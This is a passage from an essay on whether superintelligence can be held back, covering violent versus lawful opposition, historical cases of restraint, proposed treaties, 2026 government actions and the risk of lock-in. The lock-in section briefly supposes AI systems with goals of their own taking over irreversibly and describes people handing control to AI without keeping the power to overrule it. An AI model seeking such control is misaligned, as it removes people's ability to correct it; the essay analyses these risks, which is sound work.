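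In a 2015 study of real campaigns, Chenoweth and the sociologist Kurt Schock found that armed wings did not consistently help the nonviolent movements they operated alongside, and tended to reduce participation. An AI pause would need the cooperation of legislators and the laboratories' own staff, among others, and any connection to violence could easily put most of them off.

### Why harming individuals stops so little

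Advanced AI depends on knowledge that thousands of people share. Researchers publish some of their methods and take others with them when they change jobs, and several companies in more than one country are pursuing the same goal. If the leading laboratory were 24 months from building superintelligence and its nearest rival were 27 months away, permanently closing the first would delay superintelligence by only three months. Harming one person there would almost certainly cause a shorter delay, because colleagues would continue the work.

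OpenAI's board unintentionally tested how much depends on Altman when it dismissed him in November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which offered to hire them. Altman's replacements as chief executive lasted less than a week before he returned. If he had stayed away, much of the work would probably have continued at another company.

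Killings have not stopped Iran's nuclear programme either, even though it is more concentrated. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020, including Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments considered the head of Iran's past weapons work. Less than five months after his death, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a higher level than ever before. The killings may have slowed some of the work, but they also gave Iran's government a reason to continue.

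Attacks on AI companies could have similar effects. OpenAI already encouraged its staff to remove their badges before leaving the office, according to Duffy. A laboratory that fears for its employees has good reason to hide where they work and what they do. That secrecy would make it harder for rivals to check on each other and therefore to agree to stop.

### What local opposition has achieved

Residents who object to data centres have slowed construction without hurting anyone. AI companies need these huge buildings full of computers to train and run their models, and building one in the United States usually requires permission from local officials. Opponents attend hearings, bring lawsuits and vote against officials who approve projects. Most worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and few are trying to prevent the Singularity.

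Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American data center projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition by March 2025, and another $98 billion in the next three months. These totals overstate what residents achieved. Only $18 billion of the first $64 billion was for blocked projects, and the rest was for delayed ones. Some projects would have stalled for other reasons, and a developer who fails in one county can apply in the next. Still, even a small fraction of these totals represents more delay than anyone has shown attacks on people to cause.

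Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, and left a note reading "no data centers". A data centre had been approved in his district. Duffy does not report that the shooting changed the decision. Opponents of data centres elsewhere have won such decisions by persuading councillors, which becomes harder when councillors are afraid of them.

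The repaired argument holds only if force succeeds where lawful methods fail. The evidence mostly favours lawful methods, although blocking buildings one at a time cannot stop AI. If the computing power available for AI triples every year, opponents who permanently kept it a tenth lower than it would otherwise be would delay any given level by only about five weeks. Keeping it at half would delay that level by between seven and eight months. Local opposition can do more about the terms on which AI arrives, such as who pays for the electricity and who has to live beside the turbines. To hold the technology back for decades, people would need rules that also apply in other counties and countries.

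## Technologies that could have been built and were held back

Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for rules of that kind in 2000. In the autumn of 1998 he had met Kurzweil, who gave him part of his next book to read. Joy was most troubled by a passage that he learned only after reading it was by Kaczynski. It described people leaving more and more decisions to machines, because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide.

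Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, condemned Theodore Kaczynski's bombings, one of which had badly injured a friend of his, but thought Kaczynski's argument about technology needed an answer. He proposed relinquishment, a deliberate, shared decision not to develop a technology that could be developed. He was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) because all three might produce things that copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a microbe or machine that reproduces can go on doing damage after its makers have lost control of it. Joy also thought small groups would be able to make such things from knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large sites that nuclear weapons require.

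In the 1980s, Drexler's book on nanotechnology had convinced Joy that a utopia was on its way, so he felt less need to solve problems in the present and saw no sense in working all night. His reasoning was a milder version of Alex's about anti-ageing drugs. When Joy reread the book more than ten years later, he was dismayed by how little he had remembered of its long section on dangers.

Joy cited biological weapons as evidence that relinquishment can work. The United States gave them up unilaterally in 1969 because they were hard to develop but would then be easy for others to copy. Governments agreed on a treaty against them in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in history. The treaty included no inspections that might have caught this. Stopping was still the best choice for the United States, whatever the Soviet Union did.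 The United States already had nuclear weapons, so germs added little to its power, and its research could have shown poorer countries how to make them. We can therefore learn little from this case about rivals who can gain by cheating.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil shared Joy's fears and had helped to cause them, but he thought the remedy was too broad. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that nobody can cancel nanotechnology, because it comes from engineers in many industries making things smaller, not from a single project. He wrote that a country that gave up such a field would be committing "economic suicide" and would have to tell cancer patients that it had cancelled their treatments. The work would also continue underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would be the only experts.

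Ray Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One example was a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build anything that can copy itself in a natural environment. Another was a design in which tiny machines have to fetch the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central server. He also wanted regulators, police surveillance and defences similar to antivirus software.

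To show that broad bans are hopeless, Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski's claim that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and get rid of the bad ones. If that were true in general, the narrow limits in his reply would fail too, because they depend on separating the two. Joy's proposal was also less sweeping than his critics suggested. He approved of rice engineered to contain vitamin A, for instance, and wrote of relinquishing "certain" technologies within the three fields. Kurzweil said they disagreed mainly about how narrowly to define the technologies to be given up.

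Extropy Institute wanted technology to transform human beings. One of its founders wrote in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that even narrow limits would bind only the people who accepted them. The paper argued that six billion people would never agree to give up such useful technologies, so open societies should develop them faster to defend themselves. It also raised a moral objection similar to Bostrom's point about the victims of delay.

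Both replies contain predictions about what scientists and governments will do when they try to hold something back. Biologists have since tried it twice.

### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the person who grows from it can pass the change on to their children. CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made this realistic from about 2013. In March 2015, as rumours spread that somebody had already edited human embryos, five researchers asked their colleagues to stop. Akst's *Call for Germline Editing Moratorium* reports that one of them, Edward Lanphier, chaired an industry body with about 200 members. Companies that treat sick adults by editing their cells had good reason to support a halt, since a scandal over edited babies could have damaged their business.

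That December, an international summit in Washington said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" until scientists understood the risks better and there was "broad societal consensus" (Genetic Literacy Project, *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down*, 2015), but the summit had no power to punish anyone.

On 26 November 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that he had helped a couple have gene-edited twins. He had tried to disable the girls' CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but fertility clinics could already prevent a father from infecting his child by washing his sperm, so the girls gained little from an edit that risked unintended changes to their DNA. He seems to have broken with other scientists' restraint more for fame than for any advantage over rivals.

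Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui. He served three years in prison for illegal medical practices, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*, and it emerged that a third edited baby had been born. China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. In March 2019, scientists and bioethicists from seven countries called for a worldwide moratorium, which several national academies supported, according to Yeager's *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing*.

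Vinge's rule that whatever can happen will happen was right in one sense, because somebody produced gene-edited babies within three years of the summit. But this didn't start a race. Nobody has publicly reported another edited baby since those three, although the tools have become better and cheaper.

One reason to hold back embryo editing is that few families need it. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene, and a child falls ill only by inheriting both, each embryo has a three in four chance of being healthy. If a clinic makes five embryos, the chance that at least one is healthy is 1 − (1/4)⁵, or 99.9 per cent, and the parents can choose that one. If a single faulty copy from one parent is enough to cause the disease, the chance is still 97 per cent. In rare cases, such as when both parents have a disease caused by inheriting two faulty copies, editing is the only way for them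 to have a healthy child of their own. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, give this lack of medical need as one of three reasons to wait at least ten years, along with unproven safety and unsettled ethics.

Another reason is legal. Congress does not allow the American drug regulator to accept applications involving edited embryos, although privately funded laboratory work is legal, according to a report reprinted in Jewish World Review. In 2025, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, who had been married to He Jiankui, started a company to edit embryos and told NPR (2025) that she had deliberately named it Manhattan Project. It closed within months, as did a Californian competitor, Bootstrap Bio. A report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society blamed money and internal conflict. Tie announced a successor, Origin Genomics, in March 2026.

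Two companies had just stopped pursuing germline editing when Kleeman (2026) quoted Tie in the headline of an interview as saying, "There is no way to stop this". Tie has also proposed using state "Right to Try" laws to get around the federal ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, which she would not need to do if the ban weren't stopping her.

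The technical obstacles are shrinking. In June, Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported that base editing, which changes single DNA letters without cutting both strands, works efficiently in human embryos and caused no large deletions that they could detect. *Base Editing Rewrites Embryo Genomes Precisely* (Palmgren, 2026) reports that the method still makes some changes in the wrong places. The method also leaves some embryos with a mixture of edited and unedited cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't be sure about the rest.

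Governments and professional bodies have mostly responded by tightening the limits. In May 2025, three gene and cell therapy organisations asked for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the request in November because of the new companies (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). In July 2026, Japan's parliament set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for implanting an edited embryo (Jiji Press, *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*).

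These limits are narrow in Kurzweil's sense, because they forbid pregnancies but leave much of the research alone. For example, the Loke Centre for Trophoblast Research describes how a Cambridge team used base editing to study how human embryos develop. But the agreement behind the limits may be weaker than it looks. In an article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society, a reporter describes hearing from scientists who privately favour a more liberal approach but are mostly too timid to say so. What happened to He Jiankui probably discourages scientists from speaking out as well as from editing babies. If safety improves and one rich country changes its law, the restraint could end quite quickly.

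### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things mostly use one form of each. Their proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

Such a bacterium could be extremely dangerous because organisms recognise molecules largely by shape. Immune systems might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It could still feed on simple nutrients that have no handedness. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about these dangers in *Science*. They recommended that nobody try to make a mirror bacterium or fund an attempt unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up after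 studying the risks. CNRS Le Journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* recounts the warning and how researchers in many countries took up the issue.

Nobody can make a mirror organism yet. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might manage it in 10 to 30 years. Researchers want mirror-image molecules sooner than that. The body breaks down mirror-image drugs slowly, so they could work for longer, and studying the molecules might help explain how life began. Chemists can make small mirror molecules without a mirror organism, so medicine would lose little if scientists never made one.

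No laboratory has publicly broken with the consensus against creating mirror life. The synthetic biologist John Glass says almost everyone agrees that it is "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Ireland adds that preventing it is harder than one might think. The difficulty is deciding which research to restrict. A mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want a ban and others would accept heavy restrictions.

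This is close to the guideline Kurzweil praised in 2000, which was not to build things that can copy themselves in nature. It also weakens his warning that work would go underground. A secret group would need decades of discoveries that nobody has made yet, and without open research it would have to make most of them itself.

However, scientists have kept to this agreement for only two years, when nobody could have broken it. It will not be seriously tested until a laboratory is one step away from being able to break it. Adamala and her colleagues were wise to act before anyone had invested a career or a fortune in that last step, but their success so far is weak evidence that people can resist a technology that is ready to use.

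### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project shows how hard it is to stop work on a technology that is nearly finished. The United States began building an atomic bomb because it feared Hitler would get one first. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without a bomb, and some physicists on the project thought the work should perhaps stop. According to Joy, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded them to continue by arguing that the United Nations, which was about to be founded, ought to know such weapons were possible. Joy suspects momentum is the better explanation for why they continued, because the first test was only weeks away.

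One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. His departure made no noticeable difference. By the end of August 1945, the United States had destroyed two Japanese cities. The physicist Freeman Dyson later said this happened because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

In June 1946 the American government proposed giving control of atomic weapons work to an international agency. Joy notes that the plan included penalties that may have doomed it, and that Stalin would almost certainly have refused anyway. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen bombs that an aircraft could carry.

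The Manhattan Project fits Vinge's argument about competition better than either of the biological cases does. But competition can't be the whole explanation, because Germany, the rival that had prompted the project, surrendered before the first test. The United States was still fighting Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. It had also spent about two billion dollars on the project, and officials would have found it hard to justify that spending without a bomb.

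Countries showed more restraint after the first nuclear bombs existed. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Dozens of countries could have built nuclear weapons but did not, so the weapons do not prove, as the Extropy Institute's essay claimed, that nobody can prevent a technology from spreading.

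### What made restraint possible

| | Payoff to the builder | Who could build it | Ease of detection | Visibility of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Edited babies** | Small for most families; fame for the scientist | Many fertility laboratories | Hard before birth | One child at a time |
| **Mirror bacteria** | Small, since drugs need only the molecules | Nobody yet; later, a few laboratories | Hard | None before a release |
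| **Atomic bomb in 1945** | Possibly decisive in war | One country, with others a few years behind | Easy after the first test | Obvious after the first use |
| **Superintelligence** | Possibly larger than for any earlier technology | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Data centres are easy to see, but their use is hard to check | Mostly forecast, and experts disagree |

Whether a technology is held back seems to depend most on how much someone would gain by building it. Edited babies and mirror bacteria would both be hard to detect, yet scientists have mostly left them alone, presumably because anyone who cheated would gain so little. People can also hold back a technology before it has done any harm. Mirror bacteria have never hurt anybody, but biologists broadly agree about what they might do, and so far that agreement has been enough to hold the work back.

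A ban is also more likely to be broken when more people are able to break it. If 500 laboratories each have a one in a thousand chance of editing a baby in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 39 per cent. With five laboratories, it is half a per cent. But a ban on edited babies can survive a breach, because He Jiankui's experiment did not make anyone else's more likely to succeed in secret, and the three children are no threat to anyone. A ban on something that spreads by itself, such as mirror bacteria or perhaps superintelligence, might have to prevent every attempt.

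Three cases are too few to show which of these factors is decisive, and they are not a random sample. People find it easiest to hold back the things they want least, so a list of technologies they held back will make restraint look easier than it is. Such a list would also mistakenly include some technologies that were just too hard to build. In 2000 Joy thought that machines able to assemble things molecule by molecule were quite likely within twenty years. They still don't exist because the engineering is hard, not because of anything Joy or Kurzweil proposed.

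Vinge could accept most of this. His argument was about automation, where each step gives its owner an edge over rivals, whereas a gene-edited baby gives a country no edge for at least twenty years. The two biological cases show that people don't build everything they can, but not that rivals will give up something that might make one of them far richer or stronger than the others.

### Where superintelligence belongs

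Superintelligence is much closer in payoff to the bomb than to the other two. It would also be harder to give up than the bomb, because AI companies can sell each improvement along the way, which the bomb's builders could not, and their customers and investors want the next model.

Other features make AI easier to hold back. Joy expected that people could build dangerous robots from knowledge alone, but so far the most advanced AI has needed enormous buildings, as much electricity as a city and chips that very few factories can make. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Governments that wanted to restrict the supply would therefore know where to start, as they did with uranium.

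Checking what people do with the chips is harder. Joy wrote that a ban becomes more difficult to verify the more the forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one. From the outside, a data centre used to train a forbidden model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions.

The payoff also depends on whether the builder survives. If superintelligence would kill everyone, no sensible rival would want to build it first, just as none would want to be first to build a mirror bacterium. Fear had the same effect in the two-rival game. But most of the biologists who could have worked on mirror bacteria accepted the warning, while the people building AI disagree widely about how likely a disaster is, and many of them expect great benefits. Evidence that convinced them would do more for restraint than frightening more outsiders.

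### Calls for a halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could develop superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, as well as politicians and celebrities who disagree about most other things. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

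These are almost the same two conditions that the genome-editing summit set in 2015. Like the summit, the statement has no means of enforcement, so it gives nobody the power to stop a release or a training run. But the summit spoke for much of the field that would have to hold back, whereas the heads of the leading AI laboratories did not sign the statement. The statement does show that many people would support a halt.

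A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is about as pessimistic as any organisation in the field. Its paper *The Problem* (2024) predicts extinction, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, but also says that a sufficiently aggressive policy could prevent it, so MIRI rejects the view that extinction is inevitable whatever people do.

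Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed in 2022. Members would monitor runs above 10²² and require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to keep the hardware in a registered facility, where inspectors could check its use.

The numbers are fairly consistent. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, but perhaps half that in practice. Sixteen of them running continuously would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ calculations. Exceeding the limit in a month would require hiding roughly 750 chips, and training a model to compete with today's largest would require hiding far more.

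But a fixed limit would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer calculations. If the number needed falls threefold each year, a run of 10²⁴ calculations will achieve in just over four years what takes 10²⁶ now. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the part of the draft most like the limits on knowledge that Joy wanted, and it is much harder to police than chips because a few people can write down a good idea without a data centre.

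According to the draft, the treaty would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it at the time, but the political will did not exist. The treaty would give its members the power to stop training and bind each other. So far it shows only that such an arrangement can be described in detail. That still matters, because the frightened governments Vinge imagined would at least have something specific to sign.

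### What governments have done

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" and said no licence was needed, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

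A government can therefore take a leading company's best product off the market very quickly, using a law written for another purpose. Those nineteen days are evidence against the claim that nobody can stop AI companies. But a company that withdraws a model from its customers still has the model and can use it to help design the next one. Blocking a release also does little to protect against a system that is dangerous before release.

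To stop a training run, officials would have to know what a laboratory is training and act before it finishes. No government has publicly ordered a leading laboratory to halt one. The United States could probably stop a company on its own territory, since this would require legal authority and only a few inspectors. But it has no reason to think a foreign competitor would not then take the lead.

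The June order did nothing about that problem, because it restrained an American company but not its rivals. The United States can hinder foreign laboratories without their consent, and has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Such restrictions slow a rival down, but they don't make it want to stop, and they leave it little reason to trust the country imposing them.

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

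The Paris Call can't stop a release or a training run, and it can't bind rivals that didn't join. Its shared alerts may still be useful, because companies that learn about each other's accidents are more likely to agree about the danger, and restraint in the two-rival game depends on that agreement.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Almost every country belongs to the UN, so its framework could in principle include all the rivals that the Paris Call left out. But the Secretary-General can't force countries to act, and the United States and China can each veto a binding rule they dislike in the Security Council.

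A year would be fast compared with the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, more than two years after the United States gave up biological weapons, and took effect in 1975. The deadline Guterres proposed falls in November 2027, and the AI Futures Project expects that by then an AI could already match a laboratory's human researchers. If that forecast is right, governments would be negotiating at about the stage Los Alamos had reached in May 1945, with the work nearly done and a great deal of money already spent.

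## Decisions that could outlast the transition

If those negotiations fail and the Singularity comes, some earlier choices will already have done good. Curing a patient in 2030, for example, gives them extra years whatever happens in 2035. Other choices will matter to people who live through the event, such as whether to pass a law obliging someone to look after them. A few might matter to everyone who comes later, for longer than any past decision has.

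The claim that some decisions could outlast the transition needs defending, because the effects of most decisions fade. Vinge thought people could set the initial conditions of the Singularity, but a process often ends in the same place wherever it starts, just as a marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom.

### How lock-in would work

Lock-in happens when values, institutions or holders of power become so entrenched that later people cannot change them. Rulers have often wanted this. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every Egyptian god but one, and Egyptians gradually returned to the old gods after he died. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) uses both examples and argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply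 as a person, could remove most of the reasons such projects fail.

A ruler who wants a set of rules to last must first preserve it. Later judges have to guess what a written constitution was intended to mean. A digital mind that understood the constitution could answer questions about cases nobody foresaw, and engineers could store that mind with almost no errors. Suppose an archive keeps three copies, and each stored digit has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year. If a computer compares the copies every year and goes with the majority, it gets a digit wrong only if that digit flips in at least two copies in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a trillion.

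The ruler must then get the rules enforced. Officials and soldiers have wishes of their own, and regimes have fallen when soldiers refused to fire. AI systems could do all this work instead, provided they had the goals their makers intended, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that researchers could solve this problem with enough time. They also point out that failing to solve it would probably not bring back ordinary politics, because AI systems with goals of their own might take over, and people might then be unable to undo this.

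Even a loyal system has to keep learning about the world, and its values might shift as it learns. An institution could guard against this by having an unused copy of the original system judge hard cases, or by asking many copies with different experiences and following the majority. A very conservative institution could forbid any line of thought that might lead its systems to doubt its principles, which would end progress in philosophy.

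Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. If it already had military and economic dominance, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building powerful weapons or a rival institution. Copies spread around the world would let it recover from any local disaster.

Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing goals and holding off enemies are solid, but are less sure about controlling AI and preventing drift. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could stagnate. They claim only that lock-in is feasible, not that anyone will choose it. In *Possible Futures*, the blogger Borretti (2026) doubts that even a well-designed superintelligence would keep its values through billions of years of modifying itself. He may well be right, but a tyranny that lasted ten thousand years before its values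 drifted would still harm the people who lived under it.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes other ways lock-in could happen without a world ruler. People may be able to choose the preferences of the minds they create, and so pass their own moral mistakes to every later generation. They may also edit their own beliefs so that no evidence can ever change them. If planets around other stars are much easier to defend than to conquer, the first groups to settle them could keep them indefinitely.

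A ruler who didn't age could stay in power longer, though the difference may be small. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing. Coups and wars remove most dictators before old age does, so an ageless ruler would also need loyal enforcers to stay in power.

MacAskill's most useful idea is "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure itself for twenty more, then use those twenty to secure another forty. It could therefore pass the point of no return long before anyone had the technology to rule forever. MacAskill also guesses, from personal judgement rather than data, that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be.

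If lock-in is possible, the last years before it would matter more than almost any others. A decision that later people have a 1 per cent chance of undoing each year lasts a hundred years on average. If lock-in cuts that chance to one in a million, the decision lasts a million years on average, so a law does 10,000 times as much good or harm.

### What one percentage point is worth

Suppose the Singularity is certain to come in 2035. If it goes well, all eight billion people live, and if it goes badly, they all die. Suppose also that a choice people can make beforehand raises the chance of it going well from 50 to 51 per cent.

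The event happens either way, but the choice raises the expected number of survivors by 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million. If ten million people bring about this change in equal shares, each accounts for eight additional expected survivors.

If the Singularity had only a 10 per cent chance of happening, the same choice would save 8 million lives in expectation, not 80 million. So the more certain a person is that the Singularity is coming, the more reason they have to work on how it turns out. Step 3 of the argument starts from the same certainty but reaches the opposite conclusion, that the years before the Singularity have no lasting significance.

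The percentage point is invented, and it would be a very large effect for a single law or research project. Nobody has measured how any real choice affects the outcome.

### Whether this is an unusually influential time

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". Many people who give great weight to the distant future agree with him. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) gave his impression that many of those he knew saw a more than 30 per cent chance that we are.

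MacAskill (2020) thought this was far too high. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, he defined a time's influence as how much expected good a person can do by spending, rather than investing, a given amount of resources at that time. He asked how likely it is that people alive now are among the million most influential who will ever live. If humanity spreads to other stars, a trillion trillion people may be yet to come. In that case, the chance before looking at any evidence is one in a million trillion, about the same as dealing three royal flushes in a row.

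MacAskill thought that only extraordinarily strong evidence could overcome the long odds against our living at the hinge of history. Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, raising the probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times likelier if the claim were true than if it were false. A well-run medical trial that just reaches statistical significance gives a factor of about three. He argued that people who think they live at the hinge of history are more likely to have reasoned badly than to be right, since everyone finds the events of their own time striking.

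He also argued that a well-educated European in 1600, who knew too little science to protect humanity from an asteroid, would have done better to leave money to us. If knowledge keeps growing as it has since then, perhaps we should leave our money to people who will know more than we do. Invested at 5 per cent a year, it would grow 17,000-fold in two centuries.

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, replies that the first argument depends on an unusual version of the claim, and that MacAskill's definition of influence is too ambiguous to support the second. In a comment on a post about Mogensen's paper, Vasco Grilo recalculates the starting odds that this is the most important century by averaging over how long history might last, and gets just under 1 per cent. If history is equally likely to contain 200 centuries or ten million, for example, the chance that a random century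 is the most important is about 1 in 400, whereas dividing by the average length gives 1 in 5 million. But nearly all of that 1 in 400 comes from the case in which history is short, so it gives little support to the idea that we are at the start of a vast future and control it.

A better reply is that we are not random members of that future, because we know that we live before anyone has built a superintelligence, and nearly all of the trillion trillion people would live afterwards. If early decisions bind later people, only a tiny fraction of humanity, including us, could ever make them. But this reply depends on the argument for lock-in being right, and MacAskill's warning about bad reasoning applies to that argument too.

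MacAskill's 2025 estimate is hard to reconcile with his earlier doubts. If this century settles a third of the uncertainty, at most two other centuries can settle as much. The two views are compatible only if people now are in a position to shape the future but don't know how. In 2020 he gave the example of a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped all of human history but had no way of finding out. He called such a time pivotal but not influential.

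To decide what to do, people need to know whether waiting would be better, not whether they live at the most influential time ever. If lock-in is ten years away, money invested at 5 per cent a year grows only 1.6-fold before it is too late to spend it, so there is little reason to wait unless people also learn a great deal in those years.

### Not knowing which way to push

People trying to improve the outcome may make it worse. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements, partly to make it safer. OpenAI later used the method to build ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race between laboratories. Experts still disagree about whether the method has done more good than harm.

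In the earlier example, suppose a push moves the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, with probability q that it moves in the right direction. The expected effect is 2q − 1 points, which is zero when q is 50 per cent. At 60 per cent it is a fifth of a point, or 16 million lives, and at 80 per cent it is three times as much. Someone who is barely better than chance at choosing the direction may therefore do more good by finding out which way to push than by pushing twice as hard.

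This is the most serious objection to the case for acting now. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill's follow-up essay, accepts that the case "stands or falls" on how convincing the concrete actions are, and describes its own proposals as only potential. But the objection applies to some choices more than others. Nobody can say with confidence whether American or Chinese dominance would be better in a million years, but it is much easier to say that a society that can notice and correct its mistakes will do better than one that can't.

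### Values, control and the way back

The first of three choices that could outlast the transition is which values developers train into their models. Company staff currently make this choice. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving a large charitable funder to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the document that describes it. Borretti distinguishes a system that follows its operator's intentions from one that follows an impersonal set of values. The first gives power to its operator, and the second to whoever wrote the values.

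People outside AI companies have some influence over the values of AI models. Several companies publish the rules they train their models to follow, so anyone can criticise them and researchers can test whether the models follow them. Legislators can require some rules and forbid others. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules, then trained a model on the results. A model's values may not last, since companies replace their models within months. But AI now does part of the work of building its successors, so some of those values could carry over.

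Even a perfectly obedient AI system is dangerous in the wrong hands, so it also matters who controls the strongest systems. A few executives and boards decide this now, within limits that governments set. RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that turns into lasting, self-reinforcing dominance. The same head start gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If AI capability doubles every six months, a company that is six months ahead has systems twice as capable as its rival's. If an intelligence explosion shortens the doubling time to one month, the company's systems are 64 times as capable.

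Legislators could require several people to approve the most consequential uses of such systems, and independent inspectors could check that no executive has given a model secret instructions. Staff have power too. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, the employees who threatened to leave did much to bring him back. But spreading control more widely isn't always safer, because each additional owner of a dangerous system might misuse it.

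The third choice is whether people keep the power to take back what they hand over to AI. The philosopher Émile Torres's hostile account, *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), describes *AI 2040* as a scenario in which people willingly give all power to trustworthy AI systems. Torres objects that a tiny group is planning this when almost all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want it. No survey supports that claim, but it is a good objection in itself that nobody has asked those people.

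People might also hand over power without deciding to. A ministry could let AI assess benefit claims, an army could let it choose targets, and after some years nobody would remember how to do the work without it. Managers, ministers and generals are already making early decisions of this kind. Unions, courts, professional bodies and voters can press them to keep a person who can overrule the system and staff who can still do the job, and to make the system's authority expire unless somebody renews it. If a handover has a 10 per cent chance of being a mistake, and people would notice and undo seven mistakes in ten, the chance of a lasting mistake falls to 3 per cent.

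If people can reverse past decisions, they can undo good arrangements as well as bad ones. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. That seems sensible, though it would fail if AI could persuade voters of almost anything.

### Leaving or staying

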